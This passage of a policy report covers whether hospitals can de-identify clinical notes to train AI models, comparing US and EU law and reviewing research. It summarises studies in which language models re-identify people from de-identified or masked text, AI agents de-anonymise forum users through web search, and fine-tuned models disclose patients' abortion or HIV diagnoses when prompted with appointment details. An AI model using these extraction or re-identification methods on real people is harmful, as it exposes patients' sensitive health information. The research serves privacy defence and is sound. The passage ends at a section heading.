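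In July 2025, the Privacy Commissioner closed the inquiries without further action. She was satisfied that the data was no longer personal information, because I-MED had made the risk of re-identification low enough and had sound controls over the data. Annalise.ai had reported a very small number of cases in which identifying details were not removed, and the companies had then deleted or de-identified that material. OAIC staff found no identifiable information in the samples they reviewed.

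The outcome is encouraging for hospitals, but it has limits as a precedent. These were preliminary inquiries, and the Commissioner expressly did not endorse I-MED's practices. Much of her reasoning also depends on the data having gone to a single company that could not publish it. A general-purpose model that repeated its training text to the public would undermine that reasoning.

European regulators have been less willing to accept hashed or coded records as anonymous. In June 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined a company called THIN €15,000. THIN had asked general practitioners to install an add-on to their practice software that removed patients' names, replaced each patient's identifier with a hashed code, and sent the data to a research database. The Garante found that the data was pseudonymised rather than anonymous, because the code still distinguished each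 patient from the others. THIN therefore needed a legal basis for processing health data, and it did not have one.

In September 2024, the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Cegedim Santé €800,000. The company sells software to medical practices and invited some of the doctors using it to contribute patient data for studies by the company's customers. The data included year of birth, sex, medical history, diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, and a unique code linked all of one doctor's entries about the same patient. The CNIL found that this link made it possible to follow a patient's care over time and isolate that patient in the database. The amount of detail about each person created a real risk of re-identification, so the data was personal, and Cegedim Santé had processed it without the authorisation that French law required. Part of the fine was for a separate breach,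 the automatic collection of patients' reimbursement histories.

Both European decisions came before *EDPS v SRB*. A company in THIN's position could now argue more strongly that it had no means of identifying anyone itself. It would still have to address how detailed the records are, which was central to the French decision. An AI developer needs codes that link a patient's visits less than a research database does, because it can train on separate notes. Removing the codes would answer part of the regulators' objection, but the model would then learn less about how illnesses develop.

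I-MED's hashing might not have satisfied Safe Harbor either. HHS says that hospitals must generally remove any code derived from PHI, and that hashing without a secret key leaves the code open to attack. Someone with a list of patient numbers could hash each one and look for matches. A US hospital using I-MED's method would probably need an expert's determination.

In a resolution of 15 September 2026, Canada's federal, provincial and territorial privacy regulators urge health AI developers to use de-identified or synthetic data "wherever possible", and to make sure that they know where training data came from and that its source was lawful. They also warn that AI systems may re-identify people by combining de-identified datasets with other information. The resolution isn't binding and doesn't set a test for de-identification, but it suggests that the regulators will expect safeguards to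 continue after a hospital has removed the names.

### The same notes under both laws

Suppose the hospital group's archive contains this note:

> Mrs Alvarez, 67, was admitted on 3 March 2019 with a broken hip after a fall at Hobb's Bakery, where she works. Dr Novak operated the next day. She keeps bees and has led her church choir since her husband died in 2011.

Software set up for Safe Harbor would turn it into something like this:

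> [Patient], 67, was admitted in 2019 with a broken hip after a fall at [employer], where she works. Dr Novak operated the next day. [Patient] keeps bees and has led her church choir since her husband died in 2011.

In the United States, the edited note probably passes. It no longer contains the listed identifiers, and HHS requires the removal of patients' names, not their doctors'. Being a choir leader who keeps bees is probably not a unique characteristic under the catch-all, because many towns have a choir leader and some of those leaders keep bees. The hospital also does not know that these details identify Mrs Alvarez.

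In the EU, the law still covers the same note, at least while the hospital holds it. Even if the hospital deleted any code connecting the note to her file, it could find her by searching its own records for the sentence about bees, because the edited text is almost a word-for-word copy of the original.

An EU developer's position is less certain. If a parish newsletter on the web names a choir leader who keeps bees, the developer may already have a copy, and matching it to the patient's record might take little effort. In *EDPS v SRB*, Deloitte had only coded comments about a failed bank, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model holds vast amounts of text about named people and has software that is good at connecting passages. To rely safely on that case, the developer would need evidence that it could not identify patients, such as the results of a serious attempt to identify them.

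| Detail | Under Safe Harbor | Under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's name | May stay | Personal data about the surgeon |
| Bees and choir | May stay unless they are unique to her or the hospital knows they identify her | Personal data if somebody could reasonably use them to find her |
| Original note in the hospital's files | Does not affect the result | Keeps the edited note personal in the hospital's hands |
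| Exact admission date | Must go | May stay if nobody could reasonably use it to identify her |

Data can also fail Safe Harbor but may still be anonymous under the GDPR. A list of blood pressure readings with exact dates, but no patient codes or hospital name, fails Safe Harbor because HHS says a hospital must remove such dates even from test results. Under the GDPR, the list could well be anonymous, since nobody has a practical way to connect a reading to a person. An expert could clear it under HIPAA for the same reason.

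A US hospital group could therefore supply the notes of the 670,000 patients who did not consent, if an expert found the risk of re-identification very small. An EU group could reduce that risk by removing the surgeon's name and the sentence about bees, and the file might then be anonymous in the developer's hands. The group would still need its own legal ground for preparing and sending the file.

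## How well does de-identification work on clinical notes?

De-identification software can miss a name, date or place that it should have removed. Even if it removes everything on its list, somebody could still work out who the patient is from the rest of the note. Better software mainly helps with missed identifiers. It is harder to stop people from identifying the patient from the remaining text, because the clues include the illnesses and events that make the note useful.

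### How the software finds identifiers

Rule-based tools look for patterns, such as the format of a phone number, and check words against dictionaries of names and places. They work especially well when the hospital gives them the patient's name from the coded part of the record. Ford and colleagues report that a London mental health trust found 98% of identifiers this way, and that an Australian system removed every patient name.

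Trained tools are neural networks that learned from notes in which people had marked the identifiers. They use the surrounding words to help tell the month of May from a nurse called May. The newest tools prompt a large language model with a description of what to remove, sometimes with a few examples. A hospital that doesn't want to send names to an outside company can run a smaller language model on its own computers.

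Researchers test a de-identification tool on notes in which people have marked every identifier they could find. Recall is the share of those identifiers that the tool finds, and precision is the share of the tool's removals that were identifiers. A tool that deleted every word would have perfect recall but would leave nothing to train on. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) reports a test in which Philter, a widely used rule-based tool, found 91% of the identifiers in a set of nursing notes, but only 7% of its removals were identifiers.

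### Results on unfamiliar notes

De-identification tools often do much worse on notes unlike the ones their developers worked with. Moore, Ranisau and colleagues (2023), in *Pyclipse, a library for deidentification of free-text clinical notes*, ran six open-source tools on six collections of notes. The table shows the recall of four of the tools for names alone.

| Tool | Method | 2014 benchmark records | Boston nursing notes | Toronto radiology reports |
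|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Trained | 72.2% | 38.6% | 14.2% |
| PyDeID | Rules and dictionaries | 94.0% | 96.9% | 56.5% |
| PhysioNet-deid | Rules and dictionaries | 81.2% | 96.9% | 49.6% |
| Philter | Rules and dictionaries | 90.2% | 67.5% | 55.8% |

The trained model found 39% of the names in the Boston notes, while two dictionary tools found 97%. However, both dictionary tools' developers had used notes from that hospital to build them. Philter, which was developed elsewhere, found 67.5%. No tool found more than 57% of the names in the Toronto reports. The Boston comparison also used only 228 words from names, mostly the names of staff.

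Newer trained tools can do better. On the same Boston notes, Burkin found that a model from Stanford and the University of Pennsylvania had 96% recall across all types of identifier. Burkin's toolkit, which combines rules, a trained model and a language model, reached 98.9%. On discharge summaries filled with invented identifiers, recall fell to 74% for the Stanford and Pennsylvania model and 95% for Burkin's toolkit. Burkin was testing his own product, but he fixed the test plan before the final run and published the unfavorable results.

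Recall also varies by type of identifier. *SHIELD* (Posada, Datta and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on 1,381 varied notes from Stanford. One model found 97% of dates and 96% of phone numbers, but none of the four found more than 66% of locations. The team then trained a small model that a hospital could run on an ordinary workstation. It found 79% of the hospital names in the Stanford notes and 39% of those in records from elsewhere.

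### Identifiers missing from the answer key

Recall figures are only as reliable as the annotations they are measured against. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models and two specialised tools on 100 notes from the children's cancer service at Texas Children's Hospital. Three annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers in the notes. The best language model overall, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 96% of them, compared with 76% for Stanford's TiDE, which ran without its usual list of each patient's details.

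Of the 211 identifiers that Sonnet missed, 61 were local terms, such as "TCH" for the hospital or the name of one of its buildings. A general list of identifiers does not indicate that these terms count as identifiers. When the researchers added the main types of local term to the instructions, Sonnet found 48 of the 61.

The annotators had missed many local terms too. The language models removed 414 items that were not in the answer key, which counted as mistakes in the scoring. An expert reviewed 49 of these items and judged them all to be identifiers. The team then corrected the key for the ten notes with the most disagreement, adding 227 identifiers. With the original instructions, Sonnet's recall on those notes fell from 97% to 85%. The drop would probably be smaller on typical notes, because the team had picked the ones where the key looked worst. Even so, published recall figures from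 other studies may be too high if their annotators missed the same kinds of terms.

Most of the added terms were names of hospitals, buildings and operating rooms, which do not identify a patient by themselves. But as Palacios and colleagues note, a specialist clinic, a rare diagnosis and a date can together point to one child. A developer would already know which hospital supplied the notes, but someone who saw the text later might learn this only from a term the software had missed.

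### What 99% recall leaves behind

Suppose the hospital group's 10 million notes contain five identifiers each, or 50 million in all. At 99% recall, the software would miss 500,000 of them.

Both assumptions are fairly favorable to the software. Only the best results above reach 99% recall, and at 95% the same notes would retain 2.5 million identifiers. Five identifiers per note is also fairly low. The Stanford notes average 7.4, which would leave about 740,000 at 99% recall. The cancer notes from Texas average 53, although nearly three-quarters of those are dates.

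If the misses were random, about 5% of notes would still contain at least one identifier. With ten notes per patient, about 40% of patients would have one in their notes. But a tool that fails to recognise an unusual surname is likely to miss it repeatedly, so the errors would affect fewer patients but leave more identifiers in each affected patient's notes. Patients with uncommon names could then bear most of the risk.

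A leftover identifier doesn't necessarily identify anyone. Ford and colleagues argue that part of a name or a date of birth is usually not unique enough to do so. Replacing identifiers with invented ones also protects patients better than blanking them out, because a reader can't easily tell that a missed "Mrs Alvarez" is real when many of the other names are invented. Substitution is an easy and sensible precaution, but it doesn't make 500,000 errors acceptable under Safe Harbor.

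### Re-identification before language models

People can identify patients from medical records even when the records don't include names. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the governor of Massachusetts in a set of medical records by matching them with public records. Her work influenced the design of Safe Harbor. She later estimated that ZIP code, birth date and sex could together single out 87% of the US population.

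In 2013, Sweeney compared newspaper reports with Washington State hospital discharge data that contained no names or addresses. She matched 35 of 81 patients named in the press to their records, according to Palacios and colleagues.

In 2016, Australia's Department of Health published billing records from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, for about a tenth of the population. Researchers at the University of Melbourne showed that they could decrypt doctors' identity numbers, and the department withdrew the data. The researchers later reported that they could also identify patients from facts such as childbirth dates.

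All three datasets were tables. A hospital can at least list the columns in a table that might identify somebody, then blur or delete them. A clinical note has no such columns, and its wording or the combination of events it describes may identify the patient.

### Predicting who a note describes

In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much identifying information remains in clinical notes after de-identification. They used Philter to de-identify 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, the hospital system that trained Lang1. They then trained a small language model to predict six attributes from the de-identified text: the patient's sex, borough, type of insurance, and whether their area's income was above or below the median, as well as the year and month of the note.

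The model predicted all six attributes better than chance, even with only 1,000 training examples. It identified the patient's sex more than 99.7% of the time, but its predictions of the month were only slightly better than chance. It scored 78.4% on the borough, where guessing would score 50%. It scored 82.8% with the original, identifiable notes, so Philter had removed little of the information the model used to predict the borough. With the diagnosis alone, it scored 58.6%.

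Jiang and colleagues conclude that de-identification is a paradox, since a hospital cannot remove every identifying clue from a note without also removing its medical content. The diagnosis result supports this, though the effect is small. The full-note result is harder to interpret because Philter misses some identifiers. If it left the name of a Brooklyn clinic in a note, the model could have predicted the borough from that name.

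The researchers next tried to pick out individual patients, which took two steps. They used the predicted attributes to draw up a shortlist from a list of all the patients, then chose one person from the shortlist at random. The chance of success is therefore:

**chance that the true patient is on the shortlist × chance of picking that patient from it**

For example, if a shortlist of 100 people had a one-in-three chance of including the true patient, the overall chance of identifying the patient would be about 0.33%. A longer shortlist is more likely to include the patient but makes the final pick harder. Across the many combinations tested, the risk peaked at 0.34%, or about one patient in 300. The strongest baseline, which guessed the most common value of each attribute, reached 0.0091%, or about one in 11,000.

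This attack assumes that the attacker has a complete list of patients that includes all six attributes. A voter register would not contain a person's insurance or the month of their hospital visit. The attacker also needs notes with known attributes to train the model, which the researchers had because they worked at the hospital. Other parts of the design may understate the risk. The model was tiny by current standards, and a real attacker would not choose from the shortlist at random if one person on it fitted the rest of the note better.

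Jiang and colleagues also apply the 0.34% rate to the 278 million people living in US urban areas and estimate that more than 800,000 patients are exposed. That assumes the rate stays the same as the population grows. They tested the attack on about 17,000 patients, and 0.34% of that group is about 58 people. The urban population is about 16,000 times as large, so the same six clues would produce shortlists about 16,000 times as long, making it correspondingly harder to pick the right person. A single search of the whole urban population might still find only about 58 people. To reach 800,000, an attacker would have to divide the population into groups of about 17,000, such as the patients of one hospital. The attacker would also need a complete list for each group and a way of knowing which group each note came from.

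### Matching notes to patient profiles

Researchers at Weill Cornell Medicine obtained a much higher rate. In *DIRI*, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) trained a model to match notes on heart failure patients to demographic profiles, which could include date of birth, address and record number. They then masked the notes with three de-identification tools. Even after the most effective tool had masked everything it flagged, over a fifth of the text, the model matched 9% of notes to the right patient among several thousand.

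About half of the correct matches among heavily masked notes depended on indirect clues. The model identified one person from age, sex and city because nobody else in the database shared all three. The 9% figure is probably high for ordinary notes, since the team chose the note with the most identifying details for each patient. An early version of the attack, which used the first note on file for each patient, identified 5%. As in the NYU study, the attacker needs the hospital's own patient data, so the results are most relevant to attacks by hospital staff or by a thief who has stolen a patient list.

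### Language models that search the web

A language model with web search may be able to identify people without such a list. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) collected the posts of 338 people on Hacker News, a technology forum, whose accounts linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then had AI agents search the web for the people who wrote the posts. The agents identified 226 of the 338 people (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. Each search cost between $1 and $4. In a second test, the agents identified 9 of 33 scientists from interviews about their work, although the researchers had to judge those matches themselves.

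*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested whether AI models could still identify people after names in a text were masked. The researchers generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people, and the strongest models identified just under half of the subjects. The researchers then masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of the interviews that models could identify. At least one model still identified the subject in 85.3% of the sample. Because the sample included only interviews that models could already identify, this rate doesn't apply to masked text in general. In 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published in anonymised form, Wen and Li verified 43 matches, or 3.4%.

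Neither study used patient records, and most patients are probably harder to identify than the people in these studies. Scientists publish papers about the projects they describe in interviews, and the forum users had chosen to link their accounts to their real names, but few patients publish clinical details such as their blood pressure. Still, the choir leader who keeps bees is probably easier to identify than a patient whose note contains only test results.

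Psychiatric notes are especially vulnerable to re-identification because they may tell much of a person's life story. *Anonpsy* (Lim and Kim, 2026) proposes rewriting the story instead of masking words in it. The software changes identifying events while trying to preserve the symptoms, their order and the diagnosis. It kept the risk of re-identification low in 90 published teaching cases, but Lim and Kim did not test it on real patient notes. Rewriting can also introduce medical errors, such as turning delusions of persecution into delusions of grandeur, and a model trained on the result would learn those errors.

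### Are real attacks rare?

Defenders of de-identification point out that researchers carried out nearly all the known attacks, often under favourable conditions. Ford and colleagues count only six attacks on health data, none of them on clinical text. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) found that most successful attacks had been on data that had not been de-identified to a recognised standard. The reviewers disclosed their commercial interests in a 2015 correction. All of them did consulting work on de-identification, and El Emam had founded the company Privacy Analytics.

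The low count is only modest evidence of safety. Somebody who identifies a neighbour out of curiosity, or a politician for blackmail, has no reason to publish the result. Researchers have also concentrated on tables, and the literature search for *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data* did the same. Hospitals have rarely let clinical text leave their control, so outsiders have had little to attack. The NYU and Weill Cornell studies have since shown that attacks on notes can work, at least for people with inside data.

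The argument for access controls is stronger, because in a secure environment only approved researchers would see a missed name, and they would usually have to report it. If the environment also blocks the web, nobody can run the kind of search Lermen and colleagues describe. For notes kept there, checking who has access and what they take out probably matters more than raising recall from 98% to 99%.

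A developer's private computing cluster could offer similar protection if few staff could read the notes and the contract barred them from identifying patients. The developer would also have little commercial reason to identify them. That protection would be much weaker if a thief copied the files or the trained model repeated passages from the notes to the developer's customers. The hospital group should therefore not treat the low number of past attacks as evidence that its notes would be safe outside its control.

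Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, argues in Stanford HAI's *De-Identifying Medical Patient Data Doesn’t Protect Our Privacy* (2021) that de-identification is an imperfect technical crutch. He wants the law to protect the records instead, so that researchers can use them under the same duty of privacy as doctors. He reasons that patients benefit from one another's data through better care. That reasoning applies less well to a general-purpose model that a company sells mostly for other uses.

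Before releasing any notes, the hospital group could measure recall on a sample of its own archive, using annotators who know the local abbreviations. It could also search every note for the names in that patient's coded record. As Morris and colleagues recommend, it could then try to re-identify patients from the edited notes and mask more text until the success rate falls below a chosen limit. On the Weill Cornell notes, a 1% limit would have required masking more than the fifth of the text that the best tool removed.

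## How much of a patient's record does a trained model retain?

How much a model retains about a patient depends largely on how the developer trained it. In one experiment, researchers trained a language model on a set of identifiable notes three times, then prompted it with patients' names, dates of birth and latest appointments. It correctly disclosed an abortion for more than half of the tested patients who had had one. In another, a small model trained on coded hospital records retained almost nothing about any individual. Neither experiment closely resembles the hospital group's situation, because the group's notes would be a tiny part of the training data for a much larger general-purpose model.

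### Ways to measure memorisation

Verbatim overlap is the simplest measure of retention. A researcher gives the model the beginning of a training note, has it write a continuation, and looks for runs of text that exactly match the patient's record. The usual threshold is 30 tokens in a row, or a little over 20 words, which makes a coincidence unlikely. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports the percentage of records for which the model produced at least one such run. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) mainly reports the percentage of generated text that lies within such runs, so the two papers' figures are not comparable.

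A model can also reveal a diagnosis without copying anything. If it writes that a patient takes antiretroviral drugs, most readers will infer HIV. Ronaghi and colleagues therefore used a second language model to check each output for disclosure of any of six sensitive diagnoses. The second model too often inferred a diagnosis from symptoms. A human reviewer checked 1,084 of its positive classifications that cited only symptoms and reversed 890 of them. The published results use the corrected classifications.

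Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given person's record was in its training data. The attacker usually has the record already and checks whether the model predicts it unusually well. A successful attack reveals little if the training data covers every patient of a large hospital, but a great deal if the data all came from an HIV clinic. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek and Yun, 2025) tested such attacks on Llemr, a model that answers questions about patient records, and reported "limited but measurable" leakage in preliminary results.

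Researchers can also measure retention by adding a random label, or "canary", to each patient's record before training, then testing whether the model can produce the correct label for each record.

### Telling memory from a good guess

A model can state a correct fact about a patient without having memorised her record. Mrs Alvarez, the 67-year-old in the earlier example, broke her hip in a fall. If a model adds that she has osteoporosis, it is probably inferring this from the records of thousands of similar patients, and would write the same about a similar woman whose notes were not in its training data. But her age and injury give no hint that she keeps bees, so a model that adds this detail has almost certainly memorised her note.

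For most diagnoses, it is hard to tell whether a model is recalling a patient's record or making a clinical inference. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 36-year-old with tuberculosis. Doctors would want a model to suggest tuberculosis if the patient has a cough and is losing weight. If the model suggests it when given only high blood pressure and knee pain, it may be recalling that patient's record. In the team's tests, a model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, which is a reasonable clinical inference. The team flagged another case as suspicious because the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its attempts for a 48-year-old, given little information beyond a history of falls.

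Researchers can investigate a suspected case of memorisation by changing a personal detail in the prompt and running the model again. Tonekaboni and colleagues changed the patient's age, reasoning that a prediction tied to one person would disappear after a small change. In two cases they describe, of hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the prediction stayed much the same for people of similar ages, which suggests that the model had learned a general pattern. This is only weak reassurance, since a model might still match the prompt to a patient through the other codes, whatever the age.

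Comparing patients in the training data with patients left out of it is more reliable. If the model predicts details equally well for both groups, it is relying on general patterns, and any better performance on the first group is evidence of memorization. The groups have to be alike, so Ronaghi and colleagues matched them on age, sex and number of notes. In a related method, *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) splits the data in half, trains one model on each half, and measures how much more probability each model assigns to its own half's sensitive details than the other model does. This cancels out anything that both models could have learned.

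Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning is less informative than comparing patients in the training data with patients left out of it. When Li and colleagues gave Llama 3 the first 500 tokens of hospital records it had not been trained on, it produced a 30-token match for 7.24% of them. After fine-tuning on those records, it did so for 28.17%. Training had an effect, but some of the increase may come from learning the hospital's standard phrases, which the model could have picked up from any patient's records. The records of patients left out of training would have contained the same phrases, so testing the model on them would have shown how much of the increase was specific to individuals.

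Canaries avoid the problem altogether. If a coin toss decides each patient's label, nothing else in the record can help the model guess it.

### Copied text from clinical notes

The first results were reassuring but limited. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021), Lehman, Jain and colleagues studied BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. They inserted invented patient names into MIMIC-III, a collection of de-identified intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, and trained the model on it. When they tried to recover patients' conditions from the names, they did no better than guessing the most common conditions. However, they tried only simple attacks, and names were rare in the notes. They also warned that models designed to write text might memorise more.

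Li and colleagues tested Me-LLaMA, a 13-billion-parameter model whose developers continued pretraining Llama 2 on medical articles and clinical notes, including MIMIC-III. When given the first 50 tokens of a MIMIC-III record, Me-LLaMA reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens from the rest of the record for 15.32% of records, compared with 0.10% for a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. For at least 50 consecutive tokens, the figures were 5.41% and 0.02%.

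Part of that difference is probably hospital boilerplate, because Llama 2 had not had the same training on clinical notes. But the gap is too large to dismiss, and it shows that a model can memorise notes that no longer contain names. An attacker using this method would need the opening of the note, however, and so would already know something about the patient.

The same team also fine-tuned models to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health that had not been de-identified. The fine-tuning was useful. Llama 3's first suggestion was right for 54.8% of new patients, up from 48.6%. But across 10,000 outputs, the fine-tuned model reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information that reviewers could match to the source records:

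| Type of information | Pieces reproduced |
|---|---|
| Dates and ages | 2,212 |
| Names | 901 |
| Locations | 79 |

This isn't a count of exposed patients, because the names include doctors' names, the locations include hospitals, and a model can sometimes guess an age from the rest of the text. The detection software also missed some identifiers. Reviewers who read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the original notes found 30 that it had missed, along with 98 other sensitive details, including histories of drug or alcohol abuse and a patient's distress at a father's death.

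Developers often stop training when a model stops improving on patients it has not seen. At Yale, this would have limited memorisation but not prevented it. In Med-Llama-3, the second model the team fine-tuned, verbatim overlap had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the records, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. Overlap stood at 7.53% of records after the seventh pass and 11.61% after the tenth.

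Memorised text can also survive further training. Li and colleagues took Meditron, a model trained on public clinical guidelines, and fine-tuned it on medical exam questions. They gave both versions the first 500 tokens of the guidelines. Of the passages that either version reproduced, 87% came from both. With 50-token prompts, the overlap was 72%. They did not run this test on patient notes. Memorised guidelines are also useful in a medical model, so fine-tuning on exam questions may have helped to preserve them. Even so, a hospital has reason to doubt that training a model for a new task will remove memorised patient notes.

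### What appointment details can reveal

Ronaghi and colleagues tested a more realistic attack, because most people who might want to pry into a patient's history don't have the opening of a note. They continued the pretraining of Qwen3.5-9B, a general language model with 9 billion parameters, on 378,035 identifiable notes about 26,948 patients from 192 small family practices in the United States. The model went through the notes three times. The researchers then posed as attackers who knew different amounts about a patient and had the model write a clinical note about that person.

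The table gives the AUROC for identifying which patients had a sensitive diagnosis, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows how much better the model did on patients in the training data than on matched patients left out of it.

| What the attacker knows | Mean of six diagnoses | Abortion | HIV | Mean gain over left-out patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, job, number of children | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
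| The same, plus name | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| The same, plus name and some medicines | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| Name, date of birth, and the date, clinician and place of the latest appointment | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.22 |

An attacker who knew only public facts learned almost nothing from the model, but one who knew a patient's appointment details learned a lot. Comparison with patients left out of the training data shows that the model had memorized this information. Billing staff may know appointment details, as may a husband who has seen a reminder on his wife's phone. Adding part of the latest note to the prompt made the model copy more text but did not consistently make it reveal more about diagnoses.

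The AUROC figures cover only outputs that indicated whether the patient had the diagnosis. With appointment details, the model gave such outputs for 76 of 200 patients for abortion and 62 of 200 for HIV. The published scores imply correct disclosures for 58 of the 101 patients who had had an abortion and 31 of the 91 with HIV. There was one false disclosure of an abortion and none of HIV. An attacker would therefore often get no answer, but could put considerable trust in a positive one.

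The model also revealed more than the latest visit. When the model was given appointment details, 95.9% of its outputs contained at least one verbatim run of 30 tokens, and those outputs drew on an average of 2.81 different notes about the patient. But not all of this text was sensitive. The researchers classed 36% of the memorised tokens as template text, such as standard lists of symptoms the patient did not have, and 45% of the memorised passages also appeared in other patients' notes.

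Some features of the experiment favoured the attacker. The notes were identifiable, and the team chose patients with at least one of the sensitive diagnoses to measure the harm where it would be greatest. The training notes also had the appointment details at the top, so the most successful prompts looked like the beginning of a training note, while the prompts with only public facts did not. Some of the jump between the third and fourth rows may therefore come from the format of the prompt rather than the attacker's extra knowledge, though anyone who has worked at such a practice would know the format.

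### Models trained on coded records

Studies of coded records have found much weaker signs of memorization. Tonekaboni and colleagues tested EHRMamba2, which generates sequences of diagnoses, prescriptions and test results and was trained on MIMIC-IV, a newer collection from the same hospital as MIMIC-III. They removed codes for sensitive conditions from patients' records and checked whether the model would put them back.

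The model's AUROC for infectious disease, substance abuse and mental illness was between 0.55 and 0.62 when it was given only a patient's age, and between 0.72 and 0.75 when it was given the first 50 codes of the patient's record. This test did not include patients left out of training, so the improvement could be ordinary clinical inference, and most of it probably was. In a separate membership inference test on 10,000 patients, the model's scores barely differed between patients whose records were in the training data and patients whose records were not.

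In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, with 49.5 million parameters, on the coded MIMIC-IV records of 228,508 patients. When they gave it 320 to 400 tokens of a patient's history, it predicted the next 100 tokens only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more accurately for patients whose records were in the training data than for other patients.

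The researchers also tested whether the model would disclose depression. They compared 300 patients with depression whose records were in the training data with 300 similar patients whose records were left out. For each patient, they gave the model just enough codes to distinguish that patient from everyone in the training data. At the point where the model performed best overall, it mentioned depression in 16.4% of its attempts for the first group and 16.8% for the second, so it showed no sign of remembering the diagnosis. The test might have missed some memory, though, because depression could appear much later in a record than the part the model generated.

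The canary test was more sensitive. The researchers trained a second model on the same records, with a random label, A or B, added to the end of each. Its AUROC for recovering the labels was 0.549 for trained patients and 0.500 for patients left out of training. The model had therefore retained a very small amount of information that it could not have inferred. It gave the correct label a probability above 75% for only one of the 228,508 trained patients, and gave the wrong label a similarly high probability for another.

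A low score might also mean that the test doesn't work. To check, Stibbe and colleagues deliberately overfitted a model by training it on only 1,000 patients until it had learned their records. The model recovered those patients' labels with an AUROC of 1.000 but performed at chance for other patients. The test can therefore detect strong memorisation of labels, though a random letter is simpler to remember than a medical history.

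### Why the results differ

Ronaghi and colleagues found serious leakage and Stibbe and colleagues found almost none, but their experiments differ in so many ways that nobody can say how much each difference affected the results.

The kind of record is one likely reason. A sentence in a clinical note can be unique to a patient, but the smaller model's vocabulary had only 4,509 tokens, and patients with the same illness share many of them. The patient histories that EHRMamba2 predicted most accurately were mostly common laboratory tests, most often with normal results. Correctly predicting a normal blood test doesn't show that the model has memorized the patient's record, and it does little harm.

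De-identification may make memorised text harder to look up without removing it from the model. In the family-practice notes, the patient's name and appointment stood beside the medical history, so a model could learn to connect them. MIMIC-III had no real names, yet Me-LLaMA still memorised parts of it. To find Mrs Alvarez's history in a model trained on de-identified notes, an attacker would have to ask about the choir leader who keeps bees instead of using her name. If the software missed her name in one note, that note could be enough for the model to connect her name to her history. Ronaghi and colleagues leave tests on de-identified notes to future work.

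Repetition gives a model more chances to memorise a passage. Doctors and nurses often copy text from one note into the next, and the patients in the family-practice data had an average of 14 notes each. A model trained on the data three times would process a paragraph copied into ten of those notes 30 times. Removing the copies is an obvious safeguard, since 37.5% of the memorised passages that were both medically revealing and unique to one patient appeared in more than one of that patient's notes.

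Longer training has a similar effect. The family-practice model predicted new patients' notes best after its first pass through the data. By the third, its predictions had worsened for new notes and improved for notes it had already seen, a typical sign of overfitting. The model might have leaked much less if training had stopped after one pass, but the published results are for the third. In fine-tuning experiments, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that memorisation kept growing until training had run about ten times as long as it should. Memorisation was also higher with smaller datasets and with larger learning rates, which adjust the weights more after each batch.

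The number of passes through the data cannot fully explain how much a model retains. Judging by the batch size and number of steps that Stibbe and colleagues report, their model went through the records hundreds of times. It may have had too few parameters to store them. It had about one parameter for every six tokens of training data, while Qwen3.5-9B had about nine parameters for every token of clinical notes. This comparison is rough, since a token of text and a medical code carry different amounts of information, and Qwen's parameters also had to hold what it had learned before.

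Finally, the attackers knew different things about the patients. The prompts used to test for depression identified a patient by a short sequence of codes, whereas a name, date of birth and appointment identify one person directly. A hospital that tested its model only with public facts would miss what a receptionist could extract using appointment details, and might conclude that the model was safe.

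### Patients hidden by an average

A few patients can be badly exposed even when the average risk is low. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* study of medical imaging models by Knolle and colleagues, in which a membership inference attack barely beat chance across all patients but succeeded almost every time for some patients. Those patients came disproportionately from under-represented groups.

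Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found a similar pattern with invented job applicants. They trained a model on 2,000 examples, most of which asked for contact details that appeared in the applicant's file. Twenty examples (1%) instead asked for the applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number that was not in the file. The model could answer those questions only by memorising the numbers, and it memorised them almost perfectly, even though training stopped when its performance on new examples was best.

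The model memorised these 20 numbers far more strongly than a model trained on the 20 examples alone. With the other examples included, it kept getting better at finding contact details, so training continued, and every extra pass showed it the 20 numbers again. A rare-disease patient's record could be memorised in the same way if it were mixed with thousands of records of common diseases. The developer would see the model improving at medicine in general and have no reason to stop training.

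Memorisation may also harm patients when nobody attacks the model. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) builds on the *Nature* study and reports that having a patient's old records in the training data shifts a model's predictions about that patient's later records, even after the patient's health has changed. A model might then give a diagnosis that fits the patient's past health rather than their current condition. Removing names from the training data would not prevent this if the model could identify the patient from the rest of the record.

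### Clinical notes in a general-purpose model

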